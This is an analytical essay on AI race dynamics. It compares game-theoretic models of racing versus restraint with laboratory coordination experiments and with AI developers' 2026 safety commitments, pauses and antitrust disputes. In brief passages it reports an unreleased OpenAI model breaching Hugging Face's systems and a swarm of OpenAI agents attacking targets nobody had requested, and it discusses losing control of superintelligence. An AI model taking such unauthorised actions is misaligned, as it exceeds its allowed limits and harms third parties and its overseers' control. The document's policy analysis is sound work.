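| 4 | 1/3 | 58% | 33% |
| 7 | 1/2 | 71% | 50% |
| 9 | 3/4 | 87% | 75% |
| 12 | racing always pays more | – | – |

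A higher payoff for the lone racer also makes promises harder to believe. If that payoff is 4, a developer who plans to race has no reason to mislead the others. If it is 9, that developer wants the others to hold back, so Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies.

The same doubt applies to what company leaders say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. If sincere, these are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but someone who secretly wants to race while the others pause has reason to say the same thing.

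### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each has an incentive to skimp on safety in order to finish first. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, giving teams information about each other can also raise it.

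*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most economically important tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they move resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

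The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about countries. He wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be unstable because being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. Another writer, Hunter Ash, argues that AI lacks the safeguard that nuclear weapons have. A country can keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack without firing them. But if building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) amounts to using it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

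In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue more cautiously that competition could lead companies to develop AI less responsibly than would be good for all of them. They leave open whether the problem would arise with a different number of developers, or with governments in place of companies.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumption usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. But a system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Rival countries would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and whoever controlled the system could overturn democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries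 would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

In their illustration, two countries get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a country should cooperate if there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too. This supports their view that verification could be far from perfect, but the threshold is low only because they set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10.

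Another of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the US considers both outcomes equally bad, it should build. To refrain, it would have to be more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer can't count on being the lone racer for long. In the three-developer example, suppose the game repeats and any racing leads everyone to race from then on. A lone racer then gets 12 once and 4 in every later round, while a developer gets 10 in every round if all show restraint. Developers can therefore sustain restraint even in this prisoner's dilemma if each round has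 at least a one in four chance of being followed by another. But the threat of everyone racing works only if rivals notice the first developer's racing and can still respond, which they may not be able to do if a short lead is decisive.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models a race in which mutual restraint has a payoff of zero and only the first superintelligence matters, so racing alone brings either victory or disaster. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

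Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but not necessarily likely. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer who puts the chance of disaster at 11 percent should hold back only when at least 90 percent sure that the rival will too. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, being 44 percent sure is enough. The post correctly replies to Ash that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the trust required does. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the 44 percent rises to 71 percent at the same chance of disaster.

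### How dangerous must racing be?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of arriving first, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating is best whatever the other country does if

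(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's average gain from speeding up. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is higher.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two countries. If a country races and wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. Pausing removes that risk but lowers the country's chance of winning. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. Its formulas allow a third possibility, in which catastrophe is so harmful that a country should pause even if its rival races.

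In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development.

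| Model | Measure of danger | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Chance of disaster, if nine times as bad as winning is good | Below 10% | 10% to almost 100% | 100% |
| Abraham and colleagues | Shared cost, in the example above | Below 2 | Above 2 | Never |
| Roussel and colleagues | Cost of catastrophe, equally capable rivals, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
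| Fudenberg and Koh | Rate of disaster while racing, in the example above | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |

The weak-link experiments are relevant only where racing and restraint are both stable outcomes. If only racing is stable, a first mover who holds back will probably lose out, and a first mover is unnecessary if only restraint is stable. The numbers are on different scales and mostly come from invented examples, so they can't show which of these situations real developers are in.

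### Does the least careful developer set the risk?

Deliberate misuse comes closest to meeting the first condition. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can look for the capable system with the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards elsewhere may achieve little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards each system's developers put in place and how they test them.

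Accidents are different, because each careless developer may add a separate chance of disaster. The table below assumes that these chances are independent and that developers who hold back add no risk.

| Chance that a single racer causes disaster | One of three races | Two race | All three race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the first row, each developer who holds back lowers the total risk by 8 to 10 percentage points whatever the others do, which is much closer to a linear public good than to a weak-link game. In the last row, restraint by two of the three developers lowers the risk only from 99.9 to 90 percent, and restraint by the third removes the rest. So if risks combine in this way, the first condition holds only when a single racer would make disaster likely, which many people who consider AI dangerous don't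 believe.

The models of AI races mostly avoid this by assumption. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole shared cost, and they list this among the model's limitations. If each accelerating country instead added an equal cost of its own, the earlier example would no longer be a stag hunt. Accelerating gains a country 2 whatever the other does, and the added cost would also be the same either way. Each country would therefore accelerate if that cost were below 2 and hold back if it were above 2, regardless of the other's choice.

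The assumption is more reasonable if the most advanced system creates nearly all the danger. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the leading firm's technology affects the risk, so everyone's safety depends on the least restrained firm at the frontier. A firm far behind adds no danger by racing until it catches up. A leader that slows down alone reduces the risk only until a rival draws level. Partial restraint therefore gives safety researchers more time, which may be very valuable if they use it well. If most of the benefit came once enough developers held back, the threshold games described earlier would fit better.

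The answer may also depend on the kind of restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is only a classification, but it makes sense because a company that adopts a safety test may give up little of its lead if its rivals don't, while one that stops training larger models may give up all of it.

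### Is a lead worth having?

The second condition fails if being ahead is valuable enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that people may overrate the value of a lead, because rivals could soon catch up through espionage or independent discovery. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which is also when losing control is most likely. If they are right, racing becomes more dangerous as a lead becomes more valuable. Their argument fits military superintelligence better than ordinary commercial products, where a company can earn a great deal from a modest lead without endangering anyone.

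In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. When the winner takes everything and the rivals are equal, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the threshold drops to 0.8 times.

Developers who are behind may be the hardest to persuade to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leading country would win 88 percent of the time if both countries raced or both paused. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader should pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.4 times the value of winning. The country behind should pause only once the harm reaches 3.6 times that value, and only if the leader pauses too. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses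 and the other country races.

Above 3.6, the leader can safely go first and the other should follow. This resembles the one-way networks described earlier, where high effort was the first player's best choice in any case. The developer with the largest lead is therefore a natural first mover, but others will follow its restraint only if they fear disaster enough themselves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits this concern, as its title suggests, but it did not use a weak-link game. The unsafe choice paid more in every round whatever the other player did, but it added to a risk of disaster. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always played unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety was therefore better only if the maximum risk exceeded about 13 percent.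 The risk fell only on the player who had taken it, so the first condition failed too.

### Will rivals see restraint and respond in time?

Even in a stag hunt, a first mover needs rivals to see its restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

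Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, since each can expect its stop to lead the remaining firms to stop. The same backward induction applies in a weak-link game where players choose in turn, and it also relies on everyone reasoning correctly. When firms learn of a stop only after a delay and suspect that a rival may never stop, the outcome depends on trust. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria if it is moderate.

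Delay in detecting whether a rival has stopped also tempts each firm to stop second, because a firm that waits for proof avoids the risk of stopping alone. Faster detection reduces the loss from waiting, so at moderate levels of trust a small improvement in transparency can make early stopping harder to sustain, although a larger improvement makes it easier.

Mutual restraint is also harder to sustain when progress is hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which firms see each other's advances only when they deploy them. At moderate levels of danger, restraint can last only if that delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. This can be reconciled with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, since knowing how far ahead a rival is may encourage a team to take risks,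 while knowing that a rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. A first mover needs to show that it has slowed down, and may have to reveal something about its position in the race to prove it.

### Do developers agree on the payoffs?

Unlike players in the weak-link experiments, AI developers don't know the payoffs exactly, and they may even believe they are playing different games. Under the forum post's rule, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent sees a stag hunt, while one who puts it at 5 percent sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever anyone else does. If one racer is enough to ruin the benefit of restraint, the more worried developer should then race too. The less worried developer has the same effect as the followers at Nottingham who chose zero whatever the first mover did, but more trust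 would not change its choice.

New beliefs about the danger could turn the game into a stag hunt. For the developer that puts the risk at 5 percent, this would happen if its estimate rose above 10 percent, or if it came to think disaster at least 20 times as bad as winning is good. Valuing the prize less would have the same effect. If the developer also believes that an unsafe system is dangerous even when it comes second, it has more reason to hold back, and holding back can become its best choice even against a racer. If it believes instead that each developer adds its own small, separate risk, the game is no longer a weak-link game.

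Roussel and colleagues think that beliefs are moving towards restraint, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. Most of this shows growing concern among researchers and the public, who don't decide how fast a company develops AI. It is weaker evidence of how the people in charge weigh the risk of disaster against the benefit of a lead.

When there is disagreement, a first mover can also change what others believe, which the weak-link experiments leave out. A developer that gives up revenue to slow down may convince others that it has seen something alarming, much as followers with vague information relied on the first move in Kyriazis and Lou's model. The signal is most convincing from a developer that was ahead and had the most to lose. If the developer was falling behind, its move could look like an attempt to slow down the leaders.

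## How do AI developers' actual commitments compare with the conditions tested?

By December 2026, Anthropic had taken a few steps to hold back before its rivals did, and OpenAI had promised to match one of those steps. Most of the leading developers' written commitments are less binding than a first move in the laboratory, where a player enters a number and can't take it back. The developers can rewrite their commitments, and some explicitly depend on what rivals do.

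### What the safety frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's original version, from September 2023, included a nearly unconditional promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

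Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, effective February 24, 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is nearly a description of a weak-link game, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since a developer who pauses alone loses out in both. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

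In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, even where its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. This clause may have changed since. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging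 Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, including version 3.1 of April 17, 2026. The company has written in the framework that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

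### What company leaders said about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He also proposed two steps that Anthropic could not take alone. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

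Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing to anything.

Amodei went further at the end of November, when he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of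 advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Terms | Does Anthropic need others to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Ongoing | No (OpenAI has promised the same) |
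| Delay in training the next model | At least six weeks | No |
| Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | No |
| The same wait for all frontier developers | 60 to 90 days at first | Yes, through legislation |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Still open | Yes, through an agreement that governments allow |

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows most clearly how much restraint depends on rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company in this position should stop unconditionally. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian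 states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. In September, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety without the discussion itself creating legal risk. Governments would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

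Four consumers cited both remarks in a lawsuit they filed that month against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm the companies' paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

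The waiver has had little support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption than the one Amodei had asked for. By calling it "moat-digging", the administration implied that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Constantin points out that companies in Europe cannot request individual exemptions, because the EU abolished them in 2004.

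All this makes a first move easier than a conditional commitment. A company can slow down by itself without an agreement, but a promise to slow down if rivals do is much closer to the kind of deal antitrust law forbids. If the plaintiffs won on public statements alone, companies might even hesitate to announce that they intended to follow.

### How many would have to follow?

The lawsuit names four companies, and the groups at Kent and Nottingham also had four members. Adding Meta and one Chinese developer makes six. With three followers who decide independently, a first mover under the standard payoffs needs each to be about 79 percent likely to match. With five followers, this rises to 87 percent under the standard payoffs and 96 percent under the harsher Nottingham payoffs.

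Groups of six have done well with a first mover, but only in the experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai, where the benefit-cost ratio was 5. Nobody knows the ratio for AI developers. The number of AI developers is therefore discouraging but not hopeless, and it would be a much bigger obstacle if dozens of companies were at the frontier. If restraint by most developers would be enough, the threshold game in Venice is the better guide.

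### Can rivals see the restraint?

At Kent, followers saw the first mover's number immediately and could be sure it was correct. Rivals learned of Anthropic's six-week delay because Amodei wrote about it. The 14-day wait is even harder to observe because it concerns how a company's own researchers use a model internally.

Embedded evaluators could bring developers closer to the laboratory conditions. Constantin describes how Anthropic gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic had begun working with them by late November, and Amodei notes that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The right to publish matters a great deal because groups in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment did better when players could watch everyone, but not when they could watch only two neighbors. An evaluator who reassures only the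 company's own management, or only one rival, may achieve little.

Access to one company isn't enough either, because each follower has to worry about the other followers. Outside checks are still uneven. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's current framework, finds that the framework relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

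Poor visibility may do less damage when the same few companies face each other year after year. Li attributes the gains from a hidden first move in fixed groups to the other players seeing that move one round late. Developers who learn of a rival's restraint some months late are in a similar position, provided the race has not ended by then.

### A fresh start or years of racing?

First movers at Nottingham did better in new groups than in groups already stuck at low effort, and none of the stuck groups had escaped by the last round. AI developers already have a shared history, which includes years of competition and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By contrast, Sahin and colleagues' first movers kept their effort up even when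 others had chosen less.

Yet the developers are making more than the minimum effort. Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework in May 2024, only eight months after Anthropic published its own, becoming the third frontier developer to do so. Companies have copied one another's testing and planning fairly readily. Their record is worse on the pace of development, where a company gives up the most by going first.

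September's statements also followed a change in circumstances. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. If rivals drew the same conclusions, they now see racing as more dangerous, which changes the payoffs as well as the mood. That combination resembles Brandts and Cooper's higher bonus, which lifted most of the stuck groups that received it out of low effort.

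Outside the laboratory, a first mover can also change the payoffs. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. If so, following the first mover brings a separate reward, which first movers in the Kent and Nottingham experiments could not offer. However, this evidence is one executive's account, and it concerns practices that job applicants notice and like, which may not include slower progress. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that a company that stays at the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

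### How firm and how large is the first move?

The six-week delay most closely resembles a first move in the laboratory, because Anthropic can't get the time back. But Anthropic used that time to protect and improve its own model, so a rival might conclude that the delay was worthwhile for Anthropic whatever its rivals did, which would weaken the delay as a sign of trust. In the New South Wales network experiment, adding a player who risked nothing by choosing the highest effort didn't raise the other players' effort, though they couldn't see that choice in advance.

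Anthropic's 14-day wait is still mostly a promise, and a small one. In the Kent study, only first moves of 6 or 7 out of 7 raised followers' effort above that of groups of three, and 14 days cannot be placed on that scale. If the right wait is 60 to 90 days, Anthropic has committed to between about a sixth and a quarter of that, and followers in weak-link games tend to match low first moves as well as high ones. A developer can raise the figure later, and loses little by taking a small step if nobody follows, but the danger is that rivals will take 14 days as the norm.

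OpenAI's clause on careless rivals resembles a conditional commitment. A company that always stays more protective than the least careful developer acts roughly like a player who promises to go one step above the lowest effort, and in theory such a promise can help raise a group to the highest effort. But OpenAI says only that it "may adjust" its requirements, which is not a rule anyone could hold it to, and a company that relaxes its requirements when a rival does is moving towards the minimum, even if it stops short of it.

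Enforcement made a large difference when groups in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment negotiated a common minimum, though they were playing a linear public good game rather than a weak-link game. Amodei's proposed legislation would work somewhat like that minimum for companies under US law. It would not cover Chinese developers, whose restraint depends on an agreement between governments that would be much harder to reach.

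Anthropic's October 19 roadmap includes a plan for a policy on its own pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How unequal are the developers?

Players at Kent and Nottingham all had the same payoffs, but AI developers differ in how far ahead they are, how much money they can afford to lose and how dangerous they think AI is. In the Valencia experiment, a member whose effort cost almost as much as the bonus for it tended to lower the others' effort. A developer with little money or a long way to catch up could have the same effect on its group.

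Amodei thinks that an AI developer leads by example more effectively when it is ahead of the others, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The results for star players in the Venice experiment give some support to leading from a strong position, but they come from a threshold game rather than a weak-link game.

Anthropic also appointed itself as a first mover. First movers who volunteered at Kent did not do detectably better than those picked at random, but elected leaders did do better than randomly picked ones in the experiment by Brandts, Cooper and Weber.

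### What the laboratory leaves out

Nearly all the players were students, and a bad decision cost them cents. People who run companies may be better at raising a group's effort, as Cooper's executive students were when they had to do it from outside the group. Company leaders also answer to boards, investors and staff, any of whom might object to a risk that a student would take. But they can explain their decisions at length, while most first movers in the experiments could only enter a number.

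Repetition is probably the most important difference. A first mover with many rounds ahead can accept much worse odds that others will follow than one with a single round. A developer that can't regain a lost lead is closer to the single-round case, and so is everyone if a disaster ends the game. Delays of a few weeks, which a company can survive and repeat, look more like the early rounds of a long game.

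The students also knew exactly what each outcome would pay, while AI developers have to guess at the outcomes and disagree about them. A developer that hesitates to follow may distrust the other followers, as at Kent, or may think that racing is safe, and its rivals can't easily tell which.

Governments don't fit the role of experimenter or player very well. They can change the payoffs for companies at home, much as the experimenters did when they raised the bonus, but the United States and China are also players in a race of their own. The experiments also included dozens of groups, so first movers counted as a success when they rescued a third of them, whereas there is only one group of AI developers.
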